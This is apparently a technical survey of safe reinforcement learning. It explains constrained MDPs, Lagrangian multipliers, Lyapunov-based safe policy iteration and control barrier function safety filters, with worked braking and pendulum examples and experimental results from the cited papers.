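# Lyapunov functions, control barrier functions and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability for preventing constraint violations in reinforcement learning

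## Safe sets and constraint violations during learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of its surroundings (for a car, its position and speed), picks an action (how hard to brake or accelerate) and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. The dynamics, the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action, are usually unknown to the agent. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over an episode, which is one run from start to finish.

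Safe reinforcement learning addresses problems in which some outcomes are unacceptable, often even during training. Control theory offers three tools for these problems. Lyapunov functions turn a limit on expected total cost into a limit at each state, control barrier functions correct the agent's actions one at a time, and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest region in which the system can avoid violating constraints.

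### Why exploration breaks constraints

An untrained agent has no basis for preferring one action to another, and it learns what actions do by taking them. A car learning to stop in front of a wall, for example, has to brake late to learn what happens when it does. A penalty of, say, 100 points per collision doesn't prevent the first collision, because an agent that learns only from its own experience receives the penalty only after it has collided. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) makes this point about safety critics, which are learned estimators of risk. A critic trained on a yes-or-no failure signal can learn only from failures, which rules out training on a real robot unless a good simulator is available.

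The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent may choose a collision with a −100 penalty if it expects more reward elsewhere. Suppose a shortcut earns 5 extra points and carries a 2% risk of this collision. The expected penalty is 2 points, so even an agent with perfect estimates takes the shortcut.

### Limits on expected cost and the Lagrangian method

Researchers therefore usually keep the two quantities apart. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a decision problem with a reward to maximise and a limit on expected total constraint cost. Each state x carries a constraint cost d(x), which is zero or positive. (Some authors write the state as x and others as s; both letters occur below.) In the notation of Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a policy π that starts in state x₀ has the expected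 total constraint cost

D_π(x₀) = E[ Σₜ d(xₜ) ],

where the sum runs over the steps of one episode. The policy satisfies the constraint if D_π(x₀) ≤ d₀. If each crash costs 1 and everything else costs 0, D_π(x₀) is the expected number of crashes per episode.

The most common way to solve such a problem is the Lagrangian method. It replaces the fixed penalty with an adjustable price λ ≥ 0, the multiplier, and trains the policy to maximise

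J(π) − λ (D_π(x₀) − d₀),

where J(π) is the expected total reward. After each round of training the algorithm changes the price in proportion to the overshoot:

λ ← max(0, λ + α (D_π(x₀) − d₀)),

with α a small step size. While the cost exceeds the limit, the price rises and the next policy is more careful. When the cost falls below the limit, the price sinks again.

Under this rule, the method guarantees safety only at convergence. The Lagrange multiplier stops changing only when the cost equals the limit, or when the multiplier is zero and the cost is at or below the limit. A training run that converges therefore satisfies the constraint, but the policies the agent runs before then may violate it. The multiplier is a running sum of past overshoots, so if it starts near zero, as it commonly does, the agent has to violate the constraint for a while before the penalty is large enough to make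 caution worthwhile. Because the multiplier reacts late, it keeps rising until the cost is back at the limit. By then it is too high and the policy is overly cautious, and the multiplier falls until the violations return.

In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on simulated robots that must avoid hazards while they reach a goal or push a box. They limited the cost to 25 per episode and combined the multiplier with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. Their variant, ADRC, estimates how the cost is drifting and adjusts the multiplier to compensate.

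| Task | Episodes over the limit, classical multiplier | Average cost | Episodes over the limit, ADRC | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RacecarGoal | 80.9% | 54.2 | 47.1% | 30.1 |
| CarPush | 68.5% | 43.4 | 42.2% | 29.2 |
| AntGoal | 0.4% | 4.7 | 0.0% | 3.4 |

A CMDP limits the average cost, so a policy that meets the limit exactly can still exceed it in many single episodes. A high share of episodes over the limit therefore doesn't show on its own that the constraint was violated, but the average costs do show this for the two car tasks. With the classical multiplier, the average cost over the whole of training was about twice the limit on RacecarGoal and well above it on CarPush. ADRC reduced the excess but did not eliminate it. On AntGoal, a legged-robot task, the average cost stayed so far below the limit of 25 that the constraint had little effect.

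### Limits that hold at every step

A CMDP can also permit too many violations even when the policy satisfies its constraint. If the limit is 0.01 expected crashes per episode, a policy exactly at the limit will crash about 100 times in 10,000 episodes. The limit doesn't require the risk to be spread evenly either. If starting positions vary, a policy that always crashes from the worst 1% of them and never from the rest meets the same limit.

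The word "constraint" can thus mean either the CMDP condition on expected total cost or a limit on the state that must hold at every step, such as the car never being past the wall. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that may let go of a glass only when the glass is on a stable surface. A policy that rarely drops the glass could satisfy the CMDP condition, but every drop would violate the state-wise limit. The two meanings coincide when d₀ is zero, because non-negative costs can have an expected total of zero only if violations have probability zero.

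Methods also differ in when the constraint must hold. Zhao and colleagues distinguish safety after convergence from safety during training, which requires every intermediate policy to comply as well. Either can be required whether the constraint limits expected cost or applies at every state. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, guarantee with high probability that every policy run during learning keeps its expected cost under the limit, though individual episodes may still exceed it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, impose a limit at every state and use a neural network to supply each state's Lagrange multiplier, but their proof concerns the policy that training finally reaches.

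Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, point out that under Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, no controller can keep a position within fixed bounds with certainty, even when the dynamics are known. A guarantee for every step therefore requires either bounded disturbances or a small allowed probability of failure.

### The constraint set and the safe set

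The constraint set contains the states that are acceptable in themselves, such as all positions short of a wall. Checking that the current state is in this set is not enough to stay inside it, because a later violation may already be unavoidable. A car that can brake at up to 4 m/s² needs v²/(2 × 4) = v²/8 metres to stop from speed v. Ten metres from the wall, a car at 8 m/s needs 8 m and is safe. At 9 m/s it needs 10.125 m, so it is still in the constraint set, but even with the brakes fully on it will hit the wall two seconds later at 1 m/s.

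The safe set contains the states from which some choice of actions keeps the system in the constraint set forever. For the car, it is the set of states with v² ≤ 8p, where p is the distance to the wall, so the highest safe speed at 10 m is √80, or about 8.94 m/s. Hsu and colleagues call this the maximal safe set and use "safe set" more loosely, for any failure-free region in which some policy can keep the system. Small regions of that kind are easy to find but can be too restrictive to be useful. For example, a parked car is safe as long as it never moves, but then it can't go anywhere.

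Such regions are useful because they are forward invariant. A set is forward invariant under a given controller if the system, once inside, never leaves. The constraint set is not forward invariant under any controller, because a car 10 m from the wall at 9 m/s will hit it even under full braking. The safe set is forward invariant under a controller that brakes fully whenever the car is on the boundary v² = 8p. Under full braking, v² and 8p shrink at the same rate, so the car stays on the boundary until it stops at the wall. Because of forward invariance, it is enough to check at each step that the next state is still in the set, rather than checking all future steps.

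### Safety filters

A safety filter puts that question to every action. It is a component that checks each proposed action and changes it when it would endanger safety. Some filters switch to a backup controller, such as full braking. Others project the action, which means that they replace it with the nearest allowed one:

minimise ‖a − a_proposed‖² over all actions a that keep the next state in the safe set.

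Suppose the car is 10 m from the wall at 8 m/s, the filter acts every half second, and the agent proposes to coast. Half a second later the car would be 6 m from the wall, still at 8 m/s, and would need 8 m to stop. The filter looks for the gentlest braking b that avoids this. After half a second the speed is 8 − 0.5b and the distance 6 + 0.125b, so the condition is

(8 − 0.5b)² ≤ 8 (6 + 0.125b),

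and the smallest solution is about 1.88 m/s². The filter applies that instead of coasting. Had the agent proposed to brake at 3 m/s², the filter would have let the action through unchanged.

The filter protects the car from the first episode because it does not depend on how good the policy is. The agent learns as if the car and filter together were its environment. Hsu and colleagues show that a filter built on the largest safe set does not reduce achievable performance, since it blocks only actions that no safe policy could use. They add that this ideal filter takes too long to compute for most robots of practical interest, so filters used in practice rely on smaller sets or approximations.

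The projection is easy to compute when the dynamics are control-affine, meaning the action enters linearly, as f(s) + g(s)a. In continuous time, the rate of change of any smooth function of the state is then linear in the action. A condition on that rate becomes a linear inequality, and finding the nearest allowed action becomes a quadratic program, which a computer can solve at every control step. Many vehicles and robot arms fit this form, at least approximately.

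### What the designer has to know

A filter needs a model to predict the next state. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues observe in *Data-Driven Safety Filters* that barrier functions, reachability and predictive control all depend on a mathematical model of the system. In the braking example, if the road is wet and the brakes deliver 3 m/s² instead of 4, the car at 8 m/s needs 10.67 m to stop. A filter that assumes 4 m/s² will approve some states from which the car cannot stop in time.

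A designer can have one of three levels of knowledge about the dynamics. With exact dynamics, the designer can calculate the safe set. At the next level, the designer has a nominal model, which is the approximate dynamics written down before learning starts, and a bound on its error. If the brakes deliver 4 m/s² give or take 1, the filter has to use 3, which lowers the highest speed it can allow at 10 m from 8.94 to 7.75 m/s. The bound may be fixed in advance or may tighten as data come in. At the lowest level, the designer has no model, only samples of states, actions and what followed. According to *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), it is typically impossible to guarantee that no policy run during training violates the constraint when agents are built on deep neural networks.

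The usual tool for learning the error of a nominal model is the Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an unknown function from data and gives an error band at each point. For every pair z of state and action it computes a best estimate μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z), which is small near the data and large far away from them. A car that has tested its brakes only at low speed gets a narrow band there and a wide one at high speed, and a careful filter plans with the weakest braking inside the band. Vignola and colleagues use a standard result of this kind. With probability at least 1 − δ, each component of the true dynamics f satisfies

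|f(z) − μₙ(z)| ≤ βₙ σₙ(z)

for all z and after every episode n. The factor βₙ includes a constant B that the designer has to supply, a bound on the size and roughness of the nominal model's error. If B is too small, the band can miss the truth and the guarantee fails with it.

Without such assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee safety while learning what untried actions do. Suppose two cars respond identically to everything the agent has tried so far, but braking harder than before would stop one car sooner and lock the other's wheels, sending it into a wall. The agent has the same data for both cars, so any algorithm must treat them alike. If it tries the harder braking, it crashes the second car, and if it never does, it can't learn that the first car could stop sooner. At the first step the agent has no data, so this problem applies to every action. Schiffer and Janson study a system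 whose next position is ax + bu plus noise, where x is the position and u is the control. Unless x is exactly zero, every choice of u is unsafe for some values of a and b, so they assume known ranges for both numbers.

Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2023), in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*, turn this reasoning into a procedure. They start with the set of all dynamics the designer considers possible and allow an experiment only from starting states that are safe under every one of them. Each observed trajectory rules out some of these dynamics, so the region of permitted starting states can only grow. For a linear system with n state variables, their algorithm for one-step experiments either safely identifies the dynamics in at most n trials or proves that safe learning is impossible given the initial knowledge.

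Prior knowledge can also take the form of a policy. Chow and colleagues assume a baseline policy that is already known to satisfy the constraint, and improve on it safely. Schiffer and Janson assume a known safe controller for the first phase of learning, and *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) makes a comparable assumption about where the system starts. The agent can follow a baseline safely while it collects data, but only the baseline's own actions are known to be safe. To move beyond them, the agent needs a further assumption that connects tried and untried actions, for instance that similar actions have similar effects. How much prior information is enough remains an open question, and Schiffer and Janson knew of no work that had quantified it.

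## Lyapunov functions for limits on expected cost

A baseline policy gives the agent a safe start, but to improve on it, the agent needs to know which changes keep the expected total cost under the limit. A Lyapunov function lets the agent check this one state at a time. Control engineers originally developed these functions to prove that a system settles down.

### An energy that keeps falling

A ball rolling on a rough floor loses kinetic energy until it stops. An engineer can predict that it will stop without computing its path, because friction keeps reducing its energy. A classical Lyapunov function L generalises this idea. It is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path the system takes under a given controller. If L falls throughout the region where L(x) ≤ c, a system that starts in that region stays there, because it could leave only if L rose. Such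 a region is called forward invariant.

Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let a learning agent choose among controllers that each lower the Lyapunov function L by at least a fixed amount Δ per step. Whichever controllers the agent picks, the system reaches the target set from a starting state x₀ within L(x₀)/Δ steps, rounded up, because L is positive everywhere outside the target set and can't keep falling by Δ for longer than that. The agent can therefore explore by picking controllers at random without losing this guarantee.

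They tested this on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth. The upright pendulum has an energy of 2 in their units, and L is 2 minus the current energy. The safe agent switched between two controllers that push in the direction of motion and so always add energy. In its first ten test trials it always got the pendulum upright, after 25.4 seconds on average. An agent without such controllers succeeded in only 50.4% of its first ten test trials, with a time limit of 900 seconds. By the end of training this second agent was faster, taking 18.7 seconds compared with 21.0 for the safe agent. One reason is that the safe agent can't push against the motion, which would turn the pendulum around faster at the end of a swing.

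The designers of those controllers knew the pendulum's dynamics. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) starts from a nominal model and uses a Gaussian process to learn its error. Its algorithm uses the region of attraction, a forward invariant set from which the system eventually reaches the goal state. It checks that L falls at each point on a grid of states, even under the worst dynamics within the Gaussian process's error bounds, with an extra margin for the states between grid points. It then chooses the policy with the largest region that passes, and collects data only inside that region. As the data narrow the error bounds, the region can grow. In simulation, the algorithm trained a neural network to balance a pendulum without ever letting it fall.

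This guarantee holds with high probability, but it requires a suitable L, an initial policy that is stable near the goal, and bounds on how sharply the dynamics and the policy can change. The grid also limits the method to small systems. With 100 points per state variable, a pendulum with two variables needs 10,000 points and a robot with six needs a trillion.

### A bound on the cost still to come

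Both methods keep a system near a goal or bring it there. A limit on collisions per episode is a different requirement, since a robot can meet it without settling anywhere. In 2018 Chow and colleagues adapted the Lyapunov function to such limits by changing what L measures. Their L bounds the constraint cost that the agent should still expect before the episode ends. For a policy π, define

T_{π,d}[L](x) = d(x) + E_π[L(x′)],

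where x′ is the next state. This is the cost at the current state plus the expected value of L one step later. Given a baseline policy π_B, a non-negative function L is a Lyapunov function if it is zero once the episode has ended and satisfies

T_{π_B,d}[L](x) ≤ L(x) at every state x, and L(x₀) ≤ d₀.

L(x) acts as an allowance. At every state it must cover the present cost and, on average, the allowance at the next state.

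Now suppose that a new policy π meets the same inequality at every state. Applying it again and again from the start gives

L(x₀) ≥ d(x₀) + E_π[L(x₁)]

≥ d(x₀) + E_π[d(x₁)] + E_π[L(x₂)]

≥ … ≥ E_π[ Σₜ d(xₜ) ] = D_π(x₀).

The chain ends because episodes have a maximum length and L is zero afterwards. Since L(x₀) ≤ d₀, the new policy satisfies the global limit. However, a policy can satisfy the global limit and still violate the inequality at some state, so the test also rejects some safe policies. How many it rejects depends on L.

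The same construction can limit the probability that the agent ever enters a hazardous region. Chow and colleagues add a flag to the state that records whether the agent has already entered it, and assign a cost of 1 only to the first entry. The expected total cost then equals the probability of ever entering the region.

### Spreading the unused budget

The simplest Lyapunov function is the baseline's own expected cost, D_{π_B}. It is also very restrictive, because it lets the new policy cost no more than the baseline from any state. If the limit is 5 and the baseline costs 2, a budget of 3 stays unused. Chow and colleagues make it available by adding a small extra cost ε to every step:

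L(x) = E_{π_B}[ Σₜ (d(xₜ) + ε) ], starting from x.

At the initial state this equals D_{π_B}(x₀) + ε E[T*], where T* is the number of steps the baseline takes to finish. Setting the sum equal to d₀ gives

ε = (d₀ − D_{π_B}(x₀)) / E[T*].

With a limit of 5, a baseline cost of 2 and 30 expected steps, ε is 3/30, or 0.1 per step.

To apply the test to individual actions, let Q_L(x, a) be the value of L when the agent takes action a in state x and follows the baseline afterwards. The inequality then becomes

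Σₐ (π(a|x) − π_B(a|x)) Q_L(x, a) ≤ ε.

At each state, the new policy may raise the expected cost by at most ε over the baseline. Suppose the baseline always takes a detour with a Lyapunov action value of 1.0, and a shortcut past some obstacles has a value of 1.5. If the new policy takes the shortcut with probability p, it raises the expected cost by 0.5p. With ε = 0.1, p can be at most 0.2. The agent can't carry unused allowance from one state to another, because L depends only on the present state.

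Instead of equal shares, Chow and colleagues also consider choosing a separate ε(x) for each state to maximise their sum. The solution puts the entire budget on the state that the baseline visits least. If the baseline visits that state 0.05 times per episode on average, ε(x) is 3/0.05 = 60 there and zero everywhere else. The agent then gains freedom only at a state it rarely reaches. Their learning algorithms use the constant ε.

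### Safe policy iteration

When the transition probabilities are known, Chow and colleagues improve the policy in rounds, which they call safe policy iteration. In each round, they first compute the current policy's expected reward and cost from every state, and use these to compute the function L. Then, at every state, they find the action probabilities that give the highest expected reward while passing the test. The test is linear in these probabilities, so each state needs only a small linear program. The resulting policy becomes the next baseline. If its expected cost is 4 and it takes 20 steps, the allowance in the next round is (5 − 4)/20 = 0.05.

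If the first policy satisfies the limit, so do all the later ones. Every linear program has a solution, because the current policy raises the cost by zero and so always passes the test. Any solution is safe by the argument above. Chow and colleagues also proved that the expected reward from any state never falls, because keeping the current probabilities is always an option in each program.

Neither result means that the procedure finds the best safe policy. For that, Chow and colleagues assume that the baseline is already close to an optimal policy π*. They measure closeness by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. Among other things, they require this distance to be, at every state, at most

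(d₀ − D_{π_B}(x₀)) / (2 T̄² D_max),

where T̄ is the maximum episode length and D_max the largest cost of a single step. With a budget of 3, at most 200 steps and a largest cost of 1, the bound is 3/80,000, or about 0.00004. A baseline that always takes a different action from π* at even one state has a distance of 1 there. The assumption will therefore almost never hold in practice, and checking it requires knowledge of π*. Chow and colleagues report that the method often came close to the optimum anyway.

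### Tests on a grid

The test problem is a 25 × 25 grid that a simulated vehicle crosses to reach a goal. Five percent of its moves go to a random neighbouring cell, and each step on an obstacle adds 1 to the cost. In the standard setting, obstacles fill 30% of the cells, the limit on expected cost is 5, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. The results are averages over 20 trials.

With known transition probabilities, safe policy iteration satisfied the limit and performed well at every obstacle density from 0 to 50%. The Lagrangian method was near-optimal at most densities but began to exceed the limit as obstacles became denser. Chow and colleagues also tested a simpler rule that caps the expected cost of each next step at d₀/T̄. It was safe but hardly improved on its cautious starting policy. Here the cap is 5/200 = 0.025, which rules out almost any deliberate step onto an obstacle,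 even though the limit allows five per episode. On a larger 60 × 60 grid, safe policy iteration took about 60 rounds of 25 seconds each, or 25 minutes. Solving a single linear program for the exact optimum took more than two and a half hours.

In a second set of experiments, the agent did not know the transition probabilities. Neural networks estimated the costs, rewards and episode lengths from samples, and another network learned to imitate the solutions of the linear programs. To make the task harder, Chow and colleagues started these runs from random policies, so they lacked the safe baseline that is the proof's main premise. The agents exceeded the limit until they found a safe policy, but all later policies stayed within it. The Lagrangian runs were more prone to violations. These results are evidence that the method can preserve safety during learning, but not that it provides safety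 from the first episode.

### Continuous actions

A linear program over action probabilities works for a short list of actions, but a robot's motor commands can take any value in a range. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses policy gradient methods, which adjust the parameters θ of a neural network in small steps. The paper discounts future costs, multiplying a cost t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1. The factor 1/(1 − γ) then replaces the expected episode length, and the allowance becomes ε = (1 − γ)(d₀ − D_{π_B}(x₀)).

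The first method, θ-projection, restricts the change in the parameters θ. It approximates the Lyapunov inequality by one that is linear in θ. Since a continuous state space would need infinitely many such inequalities, the method averages them over sampled states. A cost above the limit at one state can then be offset by a cost below it at another, so the method no longer enforces the limit at each state.

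After this averaging, the constraint is the same as in constrained policy optimization (CPO), an earlier method by Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. CPO looks for the most rewarding policy whose estimated cost is under the limit, but only among policies close to the current one, because it estimates costs from states that the current policy visits. It measures closeness by the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, which must not exceed a step size δ. Achiam and colleagues proved that the new policy's discounted cost is at most

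d₀ + √(2δ) γ m / (1 − γ)².

Here m is the largest change in expected cost, at any state, from taking one action with the new policy and then returning to the old one. For δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and m = 0.1, the permitted excess is 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100 under any policy, so the bound guarantees nothing at these values. It describes the worst case, and CPO did much better than that in simulation. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still builds on the same update.

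The second method, a-projection, keeps a separate constraint at each state by correcting the actions themselves. Let a_θ be the action that the network proposes and a_B the baseline's action. Let g be the gradient of Q_L with respect to the action, taken at a_B, which points in the direction in which the expected cost rises fastest. The method solves

minimise ½‖a − a_θ‖² subject to gᵀ(a − a_B) ≤ ε.

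If the proposed action satisfies the constraint, it stays as it is. Otherwise the nearest allowed action lies on the boundary, where gᵀ(a − a_B) = ε. To find it, add the constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ and set the derivative with respect to a to zero:

a − a_θ + λg = 0, so a = a_θ − λg.

Inserting this into the boundary condition gives λ, and the two cases together read

a = a_θ − λ*g, with λ* = max(0, (gᵀ(a_θ − a_B) − ε) / gᵀg).

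The 2019 preprint mistakenly has a plus sign before λ*g. For a one-dimensional action with a_B = 0, a_θ = 1, g = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, λ* is 1.6 and the corrected action is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, which raises the cost by exactly ε, or 0.1. With a plus sign, the action would be 1.8 and the cost would rise by 0.9, more than the 0.5 from the uncorrected action.

### Simulated and real robots

Chow and colleagues tested both methods on four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The cost limits allowed many violations. A two-legged runner could exceed its speed limit in 50 of 200 steps, and a point robot could spend 7 of 65 steps outside its permitted strip. The Lyapunov methods quickly brought the cost below the limit, while the Lagrangian method tended to oscillate around it. In many cases, a-projection learned faster than θ-projection and violated the limit less. The Lagrangian method earned far more reward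 on one version of the strip task, but with more violations. For every method, the published curves show results with the best settings found in a systematic search. On a physical robot, such a search would include runs with poor settings.

The next task was indoor navigation, in which a simulated robot with a laser scanner drives to a goal it can't see. The constraint cost measures collision energy and has a limit of 100. The Lyapunov methods reached the goal within the limit more often than the alternatives, but every method's average cost ended above 100. Chow and colleagues attribute this to neural network errors and randomness in the task, and they also consider the limit too strict.

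They then ran the policy trained with a-projection on a real Fetch, a wheeled research robot, in an office. The robot travelled 500 metres in total, through narrow corridors and around people, and avoided the obstacles in its path. It also wobbled, which it had not done in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped. The trial shows that the policy transferred to a real robot after training in simulation, but does not test whether the robot could have learned safely in the office.

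### Errors in the learned critics

The proofs for safe policy iteration require the transition probabilities. The learning versions don't, but they still need a baseline that satisfies the limit. They also replace the exact L with a critic, a neural network that estimates expected costs from data, and the proofs don't cover these estimates.

The chain of inequalities shows how much damage an error can do. If the true inequality fails by up to η at each state, every link in the chain adds η, and the guarantee weakens to

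D_π(x₀) ≤ d₀ + η E_π[T*].

Suppose the shortcut's true value is 2.0 but the critic estimates it as 1.5. A policy that takes the shortcut with probability 0.2 then raises the expected cost by 0.2 instead of the permitted 0.1. If similar errors occur at each of 30 steps, the bound rises from 5 to 8. Training can make such errors more harmful because it favours high-reward actions with low estimated cost, including those whose cost the critic underestimates. The linear approximation in a-projection adds another error, which grows as the proposed action moves away from the baseline's.

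Chow and colleagues suggest two remedies. When a policy exceeds the limit, the algorithm can ignore the reward and update the policy to reduce the constraint cost, though this happens only after a violation. The algorithm can also aim for a stricter limit, say 4 instead of 5. This helps only if the margin is larger than the error, which the designer doesn't know.

Much of the recent work on Lyapunov functions in reinforcement learning has returned to stability. In *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, Gill and Constantiescu (2025) learn a Lyapunov function from data collected by other policies, so their method needs less new experience. They tested it on a simulated pendulum and a quadrotor, but the method does not address limits on expected cost. In *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, Kushwaha and Biron (2025) list several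 other methods from 2025 that add Lyapunov terms to the reward or the training loss. They still consider it an open problem whether a learned Lyapunov function remains valid when a neural network approximates it, or when the agent meets states unlike its training data. For cost limits, the Gaussian process method of Vignola and colleagues does account for model error during learning, as long as its constant B is large enough.

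## Control barrier functions as filters on the agent's actions

A limit on expected cost leaves room for violations in single episodes. Control barrier functions are meant for limits that must hold at every step. A control barrier function (CBF) is a function h of the state that is non-negative on a set and that some available action can always keep from falling too fast. In the discrete-time form used by Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, a safety filter allows an action only if the next state satisfies

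h(sₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η) h(sₜ),

where the designer chooses η between 0 and 1.

Suppose the system starts with h(s₀) ≥ 0. Since 1 − η is not negative, h(s₁) ≥ (1 − η)h(s₀) ≥ 0, and the same argument applies at every later step. After t steps,

h(sₜ) ≥ (1 − η)ᵗ h(s₀) ≥ 0.

The set where h ≥ 0 is therefore forward invariant, as long as every state in it has an action that meets the condition.

η is the share of the current margin that the system may use up in one step. Suppose h is a robot's distance to a wall. At η = 0, h may never fall, so the robot can never move closer. At η = 1, the next state only has to be inside the set, so the robot may go up to the wall in a single step. Values in between make the robot slow down as it approaches. If a disturbance pushes the system out of the set, the condition forces it back toward the set. With η = 0.2 and h = −1, for example, the next value of h must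 be at least −0.8.

### A speed limit near a wall

Take a robot 1 m from a wall that picks a new speed v towards the wall every 0.1 s. Let h be the distance p to the wall, and let η be 0.2. The next distance is p − 0.1v, so the condition is

p − 0.1v ≥ 0.8p, or v ≤ 2p.

At 1 m from the wall, the speed limit is 2 m/s. A robot that always drives at the limit covers 20% of the remaining distance in each step, so it keeps getting closer to the wall without touching it.

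If the model may be wrong by 0.05 m per step, the filter has to assume that the robot ends up 0.05 m closer than predicted:

p − 0.1v − 0.05 ≥ 0.8p, or v ≤ 2p − 0.5.

The limit at 1 m is now 1.5 m/s. If the agent proposes 3 m/s, the filter cuts this to 1.5 m/s. In the worst case the robot moves 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2 m, which leaves the required 0.8 m.

Below 0.25 m the limit is negative, so the robot has to back away to offset a possible drift towards the wall. A robot that can't reverse has no allowed action there, and the distance is therefore not a valid barrier for it.

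### When the action is braking

Braking changes a car's speed first and its position only later. With braking b, a car at speed v covers 0.1v − 0.005b metres in 0.1 s, so even full braking at 4 m/s² shortens the step by only 0.02 m. Suppose the filter still uses distance as h, and the agent coasts towards the wall at 8 m/s from 10 m away. The car needs 8 m to stop, but the filter does nothing until the car is 3.6 m from the wall, because each 0.8 m step before then uses up less than the allowed 20% of the remaining distance. At 3.6 m, even full braking can't meet the condition, and the car hits the wall at about 5.9 m/s with the brakes fully on.

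The barrier therefore has to include the stopping distance:

h = p − v²/8.

Full braking keeps this h constant, so whenever h ≥ 0 at least one action meets the condition. At 10 m and 8 m/s, h is 2, and the condition allows it to fall to no less than 1.6 in the next step. Coasting would lower it to 1.2, so the filter immediately brakes at about 2 m/s².

*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also combines position and speed, using h = 1 − p²/2.5² − v²/3² for a cart on a track, where p is now the distance from the centre. The cart may reach 3 m/s only at the centre, and must be at rest if it is 2.5 m away. This h is valid only if the motor can brake the cart at the up to 3.6 m/s² needed near the ends of the track.

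### A filter for partly known dynamics

Cheng and colleagues assume control-affine dynamics with an unknown part:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ) + g(sₜ)aₜ + d(sₜ).

Here f and g form the nominal model, and d is its error. After each step, the difference between the actual next state and the nominal prediction gives a sample of d. A Gaussian process fitted to these samples gives an estimate μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s), and the filter assumes that d lies within kσ(s) of μ(s). At any one state, k = 2 gives about 95% confidence. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of samples, so Cheng and colleagues used only the latest 1,000 or so.

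They also restrict themselves to barriers of the form h(s) = wᵀs + q, which make the condition linear in the action. Several of these together can enclose a region with flat sides, but the curved term v²/8 doesn't fit this form. When the agent proposes a_RL, the filter finds the smallest correction a by solving a quadratic program:

minimise ‖a‖² + Kε over a and ε ≥ 0,

subject to wᵀ[f(s) + g(s)(a_RL + a) + μ(s)] − k|w|ᵀσ(s) + q ≥ (1 − η)h(s) − ε,

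with the corrected action a_RL + a inside the actuator limits. The term k|w|ᵀσ(s) subtracts the worst error within the band. For the robot at the wall, w = 1, q = 0, f = p, g = −0.1, μ = 0 and kσ = 0.05. The program then gives the same answer as before, a correction of −1.5 to the proposed 3 m/s.

The slack variable ε ensures that the program always has a solution. Its price K is enormous, for example 10¹², so the filter relaxes the condition only when no available action can meet it. Suppose the slack never exceeds ε_max at any state where h ≥ −ε_max/η. Adding ε_max/η to both sides of the relaxed condition gives

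h(sₜ₊₁) + ε_max/η ≥ (1 − η)(h(sₜ) + ε_max/η).

This is the barrier condition for a larger set, so the system stays inside that set. With η = 0.2 and a slack of up to 0.02 m, the larger set extends 0.1 m past the original boundary, so the designer would have to put the boundary at least 0.1 m in front of a real wall. The result doesn't help the robot that can't reverse. If it stands still while errors carry it towards the wall, it needs a slack of 0.05 − 0.2p, which grows as p becomes more negative.

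### Compensating and guiding

In the simpler version of the method, the filter corrects the agent's action, but the learning algorithm updates the policy around the uncorrected one. If the agent proposes 3 m/s and the filter subtracts 1.5 m/s, for example, the robot moves at 1.5 m/s but the update is still centered on 3 m/s. Cheng and colleagues object that the algorithm is improving a policy the robot never executed, possibly in a part of the state space it should not visit.

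In the guiding version, each new policy starts from the actions that the robot actually took. The controller in round k adds all earlier corrections to the learner's output before the filter checks the sum:

u_k = u_k^RL + (u₀^CBF + … + u_{k−1}^CBF) + u_k^CBF.

If the learner still outputs 3 m/s in the next round, the earlier correction already lowers this to 1.5 m/s, and the filter doesn't need to change it further. Computing the sum of earlier corrections exactly would require storing every earlier policy and solving a quadratic program for each, so Cheng and colleagues train one neural network to approximate it. This approximation doesn't weaken the safety guarantee, because the filter still checks the final action. But their proof that a policy update can reduce reward by only a limited amount applies only to the exact sum.

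### The pendulum and the five cars

The tests of the guiding version used two standard learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG. In the first task, a motor had to balance a simulated pendulum and keep it within 1 radian of upright. The nominal model overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40%. With the filter, the pendulum never left the safe range during training, while plain TRPO and DDPG violated the limit severely. Under the first filtered policy, the pendulum hovered at the edge of the range because the filter makes only the smallest correction needed. By the last policy, the corrections had fallen to zero. The filtered versions also learned faster and more reliably.

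The second task was a line of five simulated cars, with the agent driving the fourth. The reward favoured low fuel use and gaps of at least 3 m, and the barrier enforced a minimum of 2 m. The agent's model ignored drag and described the neighbouring drivers inaccurately, and every car's acceleration was noisy. Almost all runs with plain TRPO or DDPG had collisions, even late in training. The filtered runs had no violations, including those using DDPG, which never learned to drive well with or without the filter.

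### Weak points of the guarantee

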